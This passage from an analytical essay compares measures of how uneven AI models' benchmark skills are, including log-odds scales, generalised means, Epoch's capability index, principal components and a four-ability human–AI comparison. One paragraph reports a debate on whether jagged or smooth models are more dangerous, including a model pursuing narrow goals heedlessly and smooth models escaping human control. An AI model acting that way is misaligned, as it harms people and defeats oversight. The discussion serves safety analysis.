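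The percentage-point and log-odds scales sometimes agree. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reproduces scores on 17 benchmarks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google's evaluation report for the newer model. The standard deviation across the 17 falls from 29.6 percentage points for the older model to 21.6 for the newer one, and from 1.96 to 1.16 in log-odds. One contest-mathematics test, on which the score rose from 0.5% to 23.4%, accounts for much of the fall in log-odds, but without it the log-odds standard deviation still falls from 1.48 to 1.03. A fall on both scales is better evidence of narrowing than a fall on one. Still, Google chose these tests for its own report, and without human scores the standard deviations measure only how far apart each model's results are.

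### Whether any scale is the right one

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that there is currently no correct scale that would settle the disagreement, because no measure of AI capability has steps that always represent the same amount of improvement.

The argument distinguishes between a test score, what the test measures, and what people care about. Even if these are only loosely connected, scores can still be used to rank people. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better. Using scores to measure the size of a difference requires connections almost as reliable as physical laws, as the connection between a sprinter's time and speed roughly is.

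In Lewis's view, statistical models do not solve this, because they assume how much capability separates one score from another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one capability index. The method assumes an S-shaped curve between a model's capability and its score on each benchmark. On that curve, rising from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability, and rising from 50% to 88% takes two. Lewis points out that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits Epoch's data about as well.

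In the example of 90% and 50%, whether the gap narrows or widens depends on which of those two curves is used. If both tests are equally steep, the weaker skill gained more on the straight line, so the gap narrows. On the S-shaped curve, the stronger skill gained more, so the gap widens. If both curves fit the data equally well, an evaluator cannot tell from the data which happened.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites a similar result from research on human testing, that any transformation that keeps estimated abilities in the same order gives an equally valid model. It also reports the opposing view that a statement about odds has a clear meaning in itself. For example, one student can have twice another's odds of answering a certain kind of question correctly. Lewis accepts this for answering questions, but not for the ability behind the answers. A model with a thousand times another's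 odds of winning coding contests need not be a thousand times better at coding.

Reading METR's time horizons as a literal measure of capability can give odd results. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to and including Opus 4.5.

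Measuring unevenness requires even more of a scale than measuring progress does, because a step in mathematics has to be worth the same as a step in vision. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) raises the objection that difficulty may work so differently for people and AI that any common scale is wishful thinking. Lewis describes the jagged frontier as a poor match between two patterns. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and the same is true of models, but the human and model patterns correlate only weakly. People are the usual reference point, but not a privileged one. Compared with bats, humans would look uneven too, with excellent eyesight and very poor echolocation.

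Lewis still accepts rankings and rough comparisons between large gaps. Most people would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do, even though there is no unit of democracy. The argument also does not rule out measuring concrete outcomes, such as security incidents, revenue or unemployment. The chance of finishing a 20-step job is one such outcome.

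The share of people that a model beats on each skill is also a safe basis for measuring unevenness, since any rescaling that preserves order leaves it unchanged. This favours the percentile profiles that Burnell and colleagues propose, at least until a model beats everyone in the sample. Some comparisons also hold on any scale that the two skills share. For example, if a model's weakest skill improves while its strongest stays the same, the gap between them narrows.

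Lewis also concedes that some scales are clearly worse than others. For example, capability is closer to proportional to Epoch's index than to the index raised to the 250th power. A result is therefore more credible if it holds on several sensible scales than if it holds on only one. The narrowing between the two Gemini models in the two-test example also holds in log-odds, where the gap between raw mathematics and puzzle scores falls from 2.4 to 1.8.

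### Four answers from one table

Hendrycks and colleagues published scores in ten domains for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but their table does not include the human standard deviation in each domain, which is needed to calculate J. An evaluator can still calculate the spread of the scores directly. With each domain expressed as a percentage, GPT-4 averages 27% and GPT-5 averages 57%.

| Measure of unevenness | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
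|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, in points | 26.9 | 31.3 | Up 17% |
| Standard deviation ÷ average score | 0.99 | 0.55 | Down 45% |
| Standard deviation ÷ average shortfall from 100% | 0.37 | 0.73 | Nearly doubled |
| Standard deviation ÷ largest possible at that average | 0.60 | 0.63 | Almost none |

By standard deviation, GPT-5 is somewhat more uneven. Statisticians often divide the standard deviation by the average, reasoning that a 30-point difference means more when scores are around 27 than when they are around 57. By that measure, GPT-5 looks much more even. But dividing by the average treats a score of zero as a complete absence of the ability, and the result depends on whether we count points scored or points missed. If we count points missed, the standard deviations stay the same but the averages become 73 and 43, and GPT-5 looks about twice as uneven.

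The last row adjusts for the limits of the scale. If scores between 0 and 100 have an average of m, their standard deviation can be at most √(m × (100 − m)), which happens when every score is either 0 or 100. That maximum is 44.4 for GPT-4 and 49.5 for GPT-5, and each model's standard deviation is about three fifths of its maximum.

The increase in spread also depends on which domains are included. The standard deviation rises from 27 to 31 points across all domains, but from 26 to 34 without vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scores zero because it lacks those inputs.

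The gap between the best and worst domains in the table grew from GPT-4 to GPT-5 regardless of these choices, as long as the scale treats the ten domains alike. GPT-4's scores run from 0% to 80% and GPT-5's from 0% to 100%, with storing long-term memories at 0% for both. This comparison covers only two of the ten domains, however, and long-term memory storage may have improved somewhat without raising its score.

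### Averages that penalise weak skills

Another approach builds the penalty for unevenness into the average. In an ordinary average, excellent mathematics can make up for having no memory. Fourati objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, much as the weakest part can limit a machine, and replaces the ordinary average with a family of generalised means:

M(p) = [ (1/n) Σ sᵖ ]^(1/p)

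Here s stands for each of the n scores, and p controls how much strong skills can compensate for weak ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At p = 0 it is defined separately as the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores' product. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest score. For two scores of 90 and 10, the three means are 50, 30 and 18.

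Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. These are well below the models' ordinary averages of 27% and 58% (the 58% is from the earlier version of the domain scores).

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores are. To avoid this, Fourati sets a floor of 10⁻⁶ and raises any lower score to it. The choice of floor has a large effect. GPT-5's published geometric mean is 16%, which matches the formula if the scores are fractions of 1, so that the floor is 0.0001%. Raising the floor to 1% lifts the geometric mean to about 39%.

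GPT-5 has one zero among its ten scores, so raising the floor 10,000-fold multiplies its geometric mean by the tenth root of 10,000, or about 2.5. GPT-4 has four zeros, so the same change raises its geometric mean from 0.2% to about 9%. As a result, GPT-5 scores nearly 70 times as high as GPT-4 with the lower floor, but only about four times as high with the higher one. An evaluator scoring in whole points out of ten could not distinguish an ability of 0.0001% from one of 1%.

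The score averaged over p is less fragile. With the floor at 1%, it is about 12% for GPT-4 and 36% for GPT-5, so GPT-5 still scores roughly three times as high. The ratio is therefore more trustworthy than either percentage. Fourati supports the 24% by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but the two scales are unrelated, so similar percentages are weak evidence.

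Such a score also rewards improvement in the weakest skill far more than in any other. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% instead of zero for storing memories. Its ordinary average would rise by just 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. Such a large increase is appropriate if memory holds back everything else, but we can't tell from the ten scores alone whether it does.

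The generalised mean, too, depends on both the overall level of the scores and their unevenness. A perfectly even model that scored 24% in every domain would get the same 24% as GPT-5. Dividing by the ordinary average partly separates level from unevenness and gives 0.26 for GPT-4 and 0.41 for GPT-5, where 1 would be perfectly even. This agrees with the second row of the table because neither measure changes when every score is multiplied by the same number.

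### Measuring by difficulty

All of these calculations treat a model with similar scores on every test as more general than one with mixed scores. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) give a counterexample in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They compare two imaginary test-takers who each average 62.5% across six tasks. One has similar scores, with a variance of 0.016, and the other has very mixed scores, with a variance of 0.203. Sorting the individual questions by subject and difficulty shows that the even test-taker fails every question in one subject, including the easy ones. The uneven one does consistently well on easy questions and fails mainly on hard ones, so its scores differ because the tasks differ in difficulty.

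They therefore measure generality by whether someone succeeds at everything up to a certain difficulty. They plot the success rate against difficulty, written h, and define capability, Ψ, as the area under the curve. A second quantity, M, is the area under the curve after multiplying each success rate by its difficulty. The spread is then

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A system that solves every question up to difficulty 5 and none above it has a capability of 5 and an M of 12.5, so its spread is zero. A system that solves half the questions at every level also has a capability of 5, but its M is 25 and its spread is 5. A question's difficulty predicts whether the first system will solve it, but not whether the second will.

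Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied this to letter-series puzzles with 48 people and 12 computer programs. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were very capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and missed easier ones of a different kind. On a set of simple learning tasks, however, basic reinforcement learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

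This method needs no list of skills and comes close to what people mean when they complain that a model can do mathematics but can't count mugs. But it needs a measure of difficulty that makes sense for both people and models. When the researchers used two different difficulty measures for a standard flower-classification problem, the same 419 classifiers spread out quite differently. Stretching the difficulty scale also changes S, so Lewis's objection applies here too, except that a spread of exactly zero stays zero.

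### Choosing a measure, and reading it for safety

The standard deviation can show whether a model's results are more spread out than its predecessor's, but it should be computed in both percentage points and log-odds, and a conclusion should be drawn only if the two agree. J is better for testing whether a model's profile has moved away from the human one, provided the human data are good and the direction of change does not depend on the clipping limit. If a job needs every skill on the list, the lowest score or a generalised mean with a low p is more informative than any standard deviation. The spread that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define is useful for judging whether a model that handles hard problems will also handle easier ones. The standard deviation divided by the average is hard to recommend for benchmark scores, because few of them have a meaningful zero.

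Morris and colleagues give two opposed views of whether a more jagged model is more dangerous. The first, which they call the "Golem Problem", is that a model with superhuman coding or scientific skill but a poor grasp of context might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences, or help someone misuse that skill. The second is that jaggedness protects people, because a specialist model that cannot carry out a long plan across several fields still needs them to fill the gaps. This makes it less likely to escape human control than a smooth model of similar strength. They suggest that it may be a warning sign when a model's weakest abilities improve and become more even, because a task such as planning a biological attack takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge.

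They leave the choice between these readings to future research. J can't settle it, because J doesn't show which skills are strong. A model two standard deviations above people at finding software vulnerabilities and one below them at judging consequences has a J of 1.5. A model with those two scores swapped has the same J, though most people would much rather have that model running unsupervised.

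## Checking whether one general ability explains the scores

Every measure of spread assumes that different tests measure different abilities. Models that do well on one benchmark do well on nearly all the others, which is a serious reason to doubt this assumption. If a single general ability explains the scores, a model has no separate strengths and weaknesses, and the gaps between its scores show only that some tests are harder.

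Epoch AI ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks and correlated the rankings to see how closely the benchmarks agree. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A coding test therefore agrees with a mathematics test almost as well as with another coding test. Epoch's summary assigns the 0.79 and 0.68 figures this way, but one paragraph of its analysis swaps them.

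Epoch cautions that some pairs of benchmarks share only a few models, which are not a random sample, and that the correlations depend on how far apart the models' release dates are. Some of the agreement between benchmarks shows only that new models are better than old ones. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

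### How Epoch's index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) condenses this agreement into one number per model. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. A simple average wouldn't work, because few models have taken every test and some tests are much harder than others. Instead, the index uses the models that two benchmarks have in common to work out which benchmark is harder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the S-shaped curve that Lewis questions:

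expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows. A model should score 50% when C equals D. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

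Two benchmarks show how the slope matters. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Using the capabilities that Epoch AI lists for three models, the formula predicts these scores:

| Model | ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 | 59% | 72% |
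| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162 | 80% | 97% |

In these predictions, GPT-4 scores higher on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, while the later models score higher on ARC-AGI. As with METR's software tasks, a rise in a single ability is enough to change the profile of scores.

The formula fits the scores fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied an earlier version to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, for which about a fifth of the possible scores were available. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. Some of the misses followed a pattern. Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and several fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified.

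### Principal components and "Claudiness"

The index assumes that there is one ability. Principal component analysis is a way of checking how much that assumption leaves out. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and works as follows:

1. Subtract each column's average, so that each number shows how far a model is above or below the typical model on that benchmark. Analysts often also divide by the column's standard deviation.
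2. Give each benchmark a weight, and add up each model's weighted scores. The first component is the set of weights that makes these totals vary most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.
3. Look for the next set of weights in the same way, allowing only totals that are uncorrelated with those already found.

Each component accounts for a share of the variance, meaning the differences between models in the table. If one ability explained all of these differences, the first component's share would be 100%.

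Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, analyzed benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. When a model had several reasoning settings, it used the best score. It then converted the scores to log-odds and filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

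The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. The 12 largest ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model's total on this component is therefore close to an ordinary average of its benchmark scores.

To see which components could be chance, Epoch compared them with components from random tables of the same shape. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. These benchmarks had the largest weights on the second:

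| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

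A model scores high on this component if, relative to its general level, it is good at long practical tasks and weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

Epoch's method of filling gaps in the table may have affected both components. A score borrowed from similar models repeats the pattern those models show, which can strengthen existing correlations. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours are other Claude models, borrowing can also make the family look more uniform than it is. This matters because one of the components was only borderline to begin with.

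Other researchers have found an even larger general component on other sets of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variance in 12 benchmarks across 96 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

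These shares largely follow from the correlations, so a large first component is not separate evidence for general ability. If K standardised tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. Zhu's 12 benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79, for which the formula gives 81%, very close to the share Zhu found.

The first factor may also reflect something other than ability. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in an older leaderboard was a proxy for model size. Developers seldom publish the size of frontier models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. In an analysis with three factors, this cut the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true drop could be zero or more than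 30 percentage points. Adjusting for release date also removes some real progress, because later models are better.

Zhu also tested whether several factors predict a model's score on an unseen benchmark better than one average does. For four benchmarks of paid or practical work, three factors explained about 81% of the variation and the average about 77%. The factors did better than the average with linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. So the scores probably have some structure beyond general ability, but it adds little to a prediction.

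### One ability, or many raised together

Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all at the same time because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

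If the deep explanation is right, the weak skills should improve without special attention. Epoch AI argues that if the contingent one is right, every gain on every benchmark "must be paid for", and broad progress lasts only as long as developers can fund it.

Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding and long practical tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries. This may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy the data if general training were enough, but they might also buy it because it improves other skills. The two explanations are extremes, and a strong general ability could coexist with modest specialisation.

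Epoch proposes finding an unusual skill that no developer has trained for and checking whether models' scores on it correlate with the general component. A correlation would favour the deep explanation, while no correlation would favour the contingent one. It is hard to know which skills count as unusual, because developers don't publish everything their models were trained on. Tests that top models fail also attract more attention, which is the same bias as with ARC-AGI.

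Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to such a test, using three tasks that neuropsychologists give people. The test-taker has to find the missing piece of a pattern, search boxes for hidden tokens without going back to the wrong ones, and sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the overall score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict. But when the patterns were shown as images, scores on them correlated at only 0.09 with that average.

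That looks like a separate ability, but ten models are too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, and the upper end matches Epoch's median correlation for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which models play an obscure wilderness board game that they are unlikely to have memorised, may provide a better test. In early experiments models scored well below an expert and hardly improved with practice, but since the release of GPT-6 Astra the best models have averaged above the median human player. Epoch plots each model's score against the score predicted from its ECI. If the deep explanation is right, models released at around the same time should still fall close to the predicted line. Comparing models from different years is less useful, because both the game scores and the index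 rise over time. Even a close fit would leave some doubt, since training on other games might help with this one.

Training a model on one skill and measuring the others would give more direct evidence than comparing finished models.

### Why a shared profile stays hidden

Whichever explanation is right, a high correlation between benchmarks does not show that models are even. Suppose three successive models take the same two tests:

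| | Test A | Test B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| Second model | 75% | 15% | 60 |
| Third model | 90% | 20% | 70 |

Scores on the two tests have a correlation of 1, and a single component explains all the variance. Yet the gap grows from 50 points to 70. It also grows in log-odds, from 2.6 to 3.6, so the growth isn't an effect of the percentage scale.

Correlation measures whether the models that do better on one test also do better on the other. The gap between the scores doesn't affect it, because the calculation subtracts each test's average and divides by each test's standard deviation. In this example, the score on test B is always 10 points less than a third of the score on test A. Any straight-line relationship with a positive slope gives a correlation of 1, however far apart the two scores are and however fast the gap grows.

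The ECI hides a shared weakness differently, by counting it as test difficulty. Suppose models with an ECI of 150 score 20% on a mug-counting test and 20% on a research mathematics test. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the index gives each a difficulty of about 164. Most people would get nearly all the mugs right and none of the mathematics. But the data contain no human scores, so the index rates the two tests as equally hard, and its predictions match the models' scores exactly.

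The same limit applies to Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is better at mathematics than other models of its general level. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales these indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The indices can therefore show a sudden jump, or one family of models overtaking another, but not whether mathematics has improved faster than other skills over the years. Epoch AI dates faster growth in the general index to April 2024, but this doesn't show whether the gaps between skills are growing either. An extension that uses four abilities instead of one, and includes groups of people as test-takers, avoids part of the problem.

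A strong general factor can therefore exist alongside a profile quite unlike the human one, and the results of Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that it does. In the box-searching task, 11 people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full list of moves, yet several scored near zero on the harder version with images. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description containing no new information. Across all the tasks and conditions, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had a pattern of difficulty similar to the human one. The other eight models' patterns were unrelated or opposite to it.

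High scores on the general factor don't guarantee competence at everything. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI, on Epoch's own work tasks. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

The correlations are evidence against the idea that each model has its own random mixture of strengths. If that were true, a model's score on one benchmark would be a poor predictor of its score on another. A user choosing between two models can usually expect the one with the higher index to do better on most benchmark tasks, but can't tell from the index which tasks both will fail.

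### Has general ability become less dominant?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the general factor peaked in 2023–24 and then weakened as models specialised. "G" is the first principal component of the models' test scores, named after *g*, the general factor that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people's test scores correlate. The first component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores. It accounts for 90% in Krakauer's main analysis, which covers 19 models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding.

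Krakauer analysed models from different periods separately to see whether the share of variance explained by g had changed. It was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. From September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, it was 64%, but that figure comes from only four models and four tests, and Krakauer accepts that it cannot be confirmed statistically.

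Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 77% to real divergence between models, arguing that the releases in each period were too close together for general progress to explain it. But G's share also depends on how much the models in a sample differ in general ability. Suppose each test score is the sum of a general ability and a separate skill for that test, and each separate skill has a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 9, any two tests have a correlation of 0.9, and G's share across five tests is 92%. If the variance of general ability falls to 2.5, G's share falls to 77%, even though the models are no more specialised.

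Something like this may well have happened. The earlier period lasted about a year, and its models ranged from Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The later period lasted six months, and its models averaged 80% on the tests, compared with 59% for the earlier ones, so they had less room to differ. Krakauer also compared the results with randomly shuffled data and found no reliable second component in either period.

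The other main argument is that specialised abilities lie beneath G and trade off against one another. After removing G from the scores, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing G would produce almost the same average even if what remained were pure noise. The five tests have nearly equal weights in G, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. With K tests of equal remaining variance, the average correlation is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests.

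Krakauer's other results are evidence against a trade-off. All ten correlations were positive after adjusting for release date, with an average of 0.71, so models that were unusually good for their date on one test tended to be unusually good on the rest. After removing G, competition mathematics was still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with basic coding. That could reflect two kinds of ability, or just a split between harder and easier tests. Tests that respond differently to the same general ability can separate in this way, as WeirdML and ARC-AGI do in Epoch's formula.

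Krakauer also reports that the weights in G "rotated" by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was added to the data, and interprets this as a change in what it means for a model to be generally intelligent. But the rotation is small, since the old and new weights have a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 would mean they were identical.

More recent data show no sign that the general factor has split into several. In Zhu's scores, taken from a leaderboard in July 2026, the standard comparison with random data still supported only one factor. The second factor had an eigenvalue (the amount of variance it accounts for, where a single test contributes 1) of 0.91, well below the 1.57 needed to distinguish it from chance.

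Even a real fall in G would not show that individual models had become more uneven. If three models score (50, 60), (55, 55) and (60, 50) on two tests, the scores on the two tests have a correlation of −1, the opposite of what a general factor would produce, but no model has a gap of more than 10 points.

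## Comparing model generations

To find out whether a model is more uneven than its predecessor, an evaluator has to give both models the same tests and see which gaps grew. Correlations across many models can't show this. If anything besides the model changes between the two rounds of testing, the effect can look like a change in skill.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The tasks should stay the same across model generations. In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks and to different software for running them. METR (2026) reported that its estimates for individual models shifted somewhat but generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. It re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, because some were no longer publicly available, and GPT-3 and other early models would have needed major changes to use the new tools. Evaluators who may want a comparison in a year should therefore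 test today's model on more questions than they need for today's report.

The prompts, tools and effort setting should stay the same too, since GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied enormously with the harness. But a harness that suits one generation can handicap another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR instead chooses a harness for each model, using a small set of practice tasks before the real test. Keeping conditions identical isolates the change in the model, but tuning the harness separately shows what each generation can do at its best. If the two methods show different gaps growing, the harness may be the reason.

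Comparisons of model generations should leave out saturated tests, because their scores are so near the maximum that further gains don't show. A test can become nearly useless well before any model gets full marks. Cotra gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, but it had so few tasks of that length that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A successor that could handle tasks twice as long could have scored within the same range.

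Deleting saturated tests also biases the comparison. These tests usually cover a model's best skills, so removing them makes the newer model look more even than it is. It is better to replace each one with a harder test of the same skill and give the replacement to both models.

The two models should also come from one family. If one year's best model is a Claude and the next year's is from OpenAI, part of the change in skill profile comes from a difference between the two companies' models, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses this by analyzing record-setting models and, separately, the main numbered releases from three companies. It also adjusts for how often companies release models, because frequent small releases can look like faster progress.

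Finally, the evaluator has to estimate the uncertainty in the change in the gap, which is usually larger than people expect. Suppose the older model scores 80% on one test and 50% on another, and its successor scores 90% and 65%, with 200 questions in each test. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 25, but that 5-point change combines the errors of all four scores. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a narrowing of about 17 points to a widening of about 7. Getting the margin of error down to 5 points would take about 1,100 questions per test. Comparing the two models question by question can reduce that number, because both are tested on the same hard questions.

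Errors in the human data affect comparisons between model generations less than they affect a single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The estimated rate of progress changed by less than 10% in every version. Estimates for individual models were much less certain, since a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate is probably more stable because an error in the human data affects old and new models alike, so most of it cancels. It doesn't cancel when an evaluator compares two skills, because each skill has its own human data.

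### Four abilities and nine groups of people

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published an analysis that places AI models and people on the same four scales. Of the available comparisons, it comes closest to testing sense (b), whether the AI profile is moving away from the human one.

The method is an item response model, which estimates the chance of success from a test-taker's ability and a task's difficulty. Epoch's capabilities index is a model of this kind with a single ability, which can't describe people and AI together. Most people score almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, while many AI models do the opposite. If only one ability mattered, whoever had more of it should do better on both.

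The Lab therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)))

Here g is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a four-option exam, and b is the benchmark's difficulty. The weights a₁ to a₄ are positive and set how much each ability counts. Suppose a puzzle test depends only on the first ability and a four-option science exam only on the second, each with a weight of 1 and a difficulty of 0. A person with abilities of 2 and −1 should score 88% on the puzzles and 45% on the exam. A model with abilities of 0 and 3 should score 50% and 96%.

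Because the weighted abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version that requires all of a benchmark's abilities at once, which is closer to how a single weakness can stall a job, but that calculation never reached a stable answer.

The main difficulty is missing data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. With so little data, many sets of abilities and weights fit equally well. When the researchers repeated the calculation, the runs split between two sets of axes.

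They dealt with this by adding two priors, which are assumptions that the calculation combines with the scores. The first is a fixed rule that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The second is a softer assumption that each release in an AI family, such as the Claude Opus line, improves on the one before, and by more if more time has passed. With both priors, all ten runs found the same four axes. The four-axis version also predicted left-out scores far better than a version with one ability.

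| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, which are visual puzzles | Above average adults, about level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, hazardous chemistry and biology | Probably above all nine human groups | Already past |
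| Agentic capabilities | Long practical tasks, such as software repair and freelance work | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question-answering | Older reading and general-knowledge tests | Unknown | None |

The nine groups run from average adults to committees of domain experts and include two groups of high-school students. The models' profile is very different from any of theirs. The models lead in science partly because the exams reward recall across a whole field. On one chemistry test, people with a PhD in the subject score 43% and the best model scores 81%. Every model on that scale since 2023 is above the human groups, so this imbalance predates reasoning models.

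The table reports six of the ten runs. The other four fit the scores equally well but place people differently. In those four, the best models are still below average adults on fluid intelligence and are about to pass every human group on agentic tasks. The human positions on the agentic scale depend on only a handful of measurements, too few to decide between the two sets of runs.

The expert dates for fluid intelligence deserve particular caution because no domain experts or top performers took any of the three puzzle tests that define the scale. Their position on the scale comes from the rule that experts are never worse than generalists, and from whatever fluid intelligence contributes to their scores on the other benchmarks they took.

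The prior's upward adjustment for new releases is a bigger problem when measuring whether gaps are growing. If a new model has few scores for a weak skill, the prior still raises its estimate for that skill, which can make the profile look more balanced than the evidence warrants. This is why the researchers made no forecast for legacy question-answering. The tests that best define that skill were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so recent models' estimates for it come from the prior.

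All the crossing dates assume that the pace of the past year and a half continues, and the 95% intervals extend several years further. Even if the dates prove right, a model that passed people on every scale could still have uneven skills. If its lead in science kept growing while its puzzle-solving only just overtook the experts, the gap in sense (b) would widen. The dates are more relevant to Pueyo's argument that unevenness will stop mattering once a model's weakest skills exceed any person's.

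### Faster progress in mathematics and code

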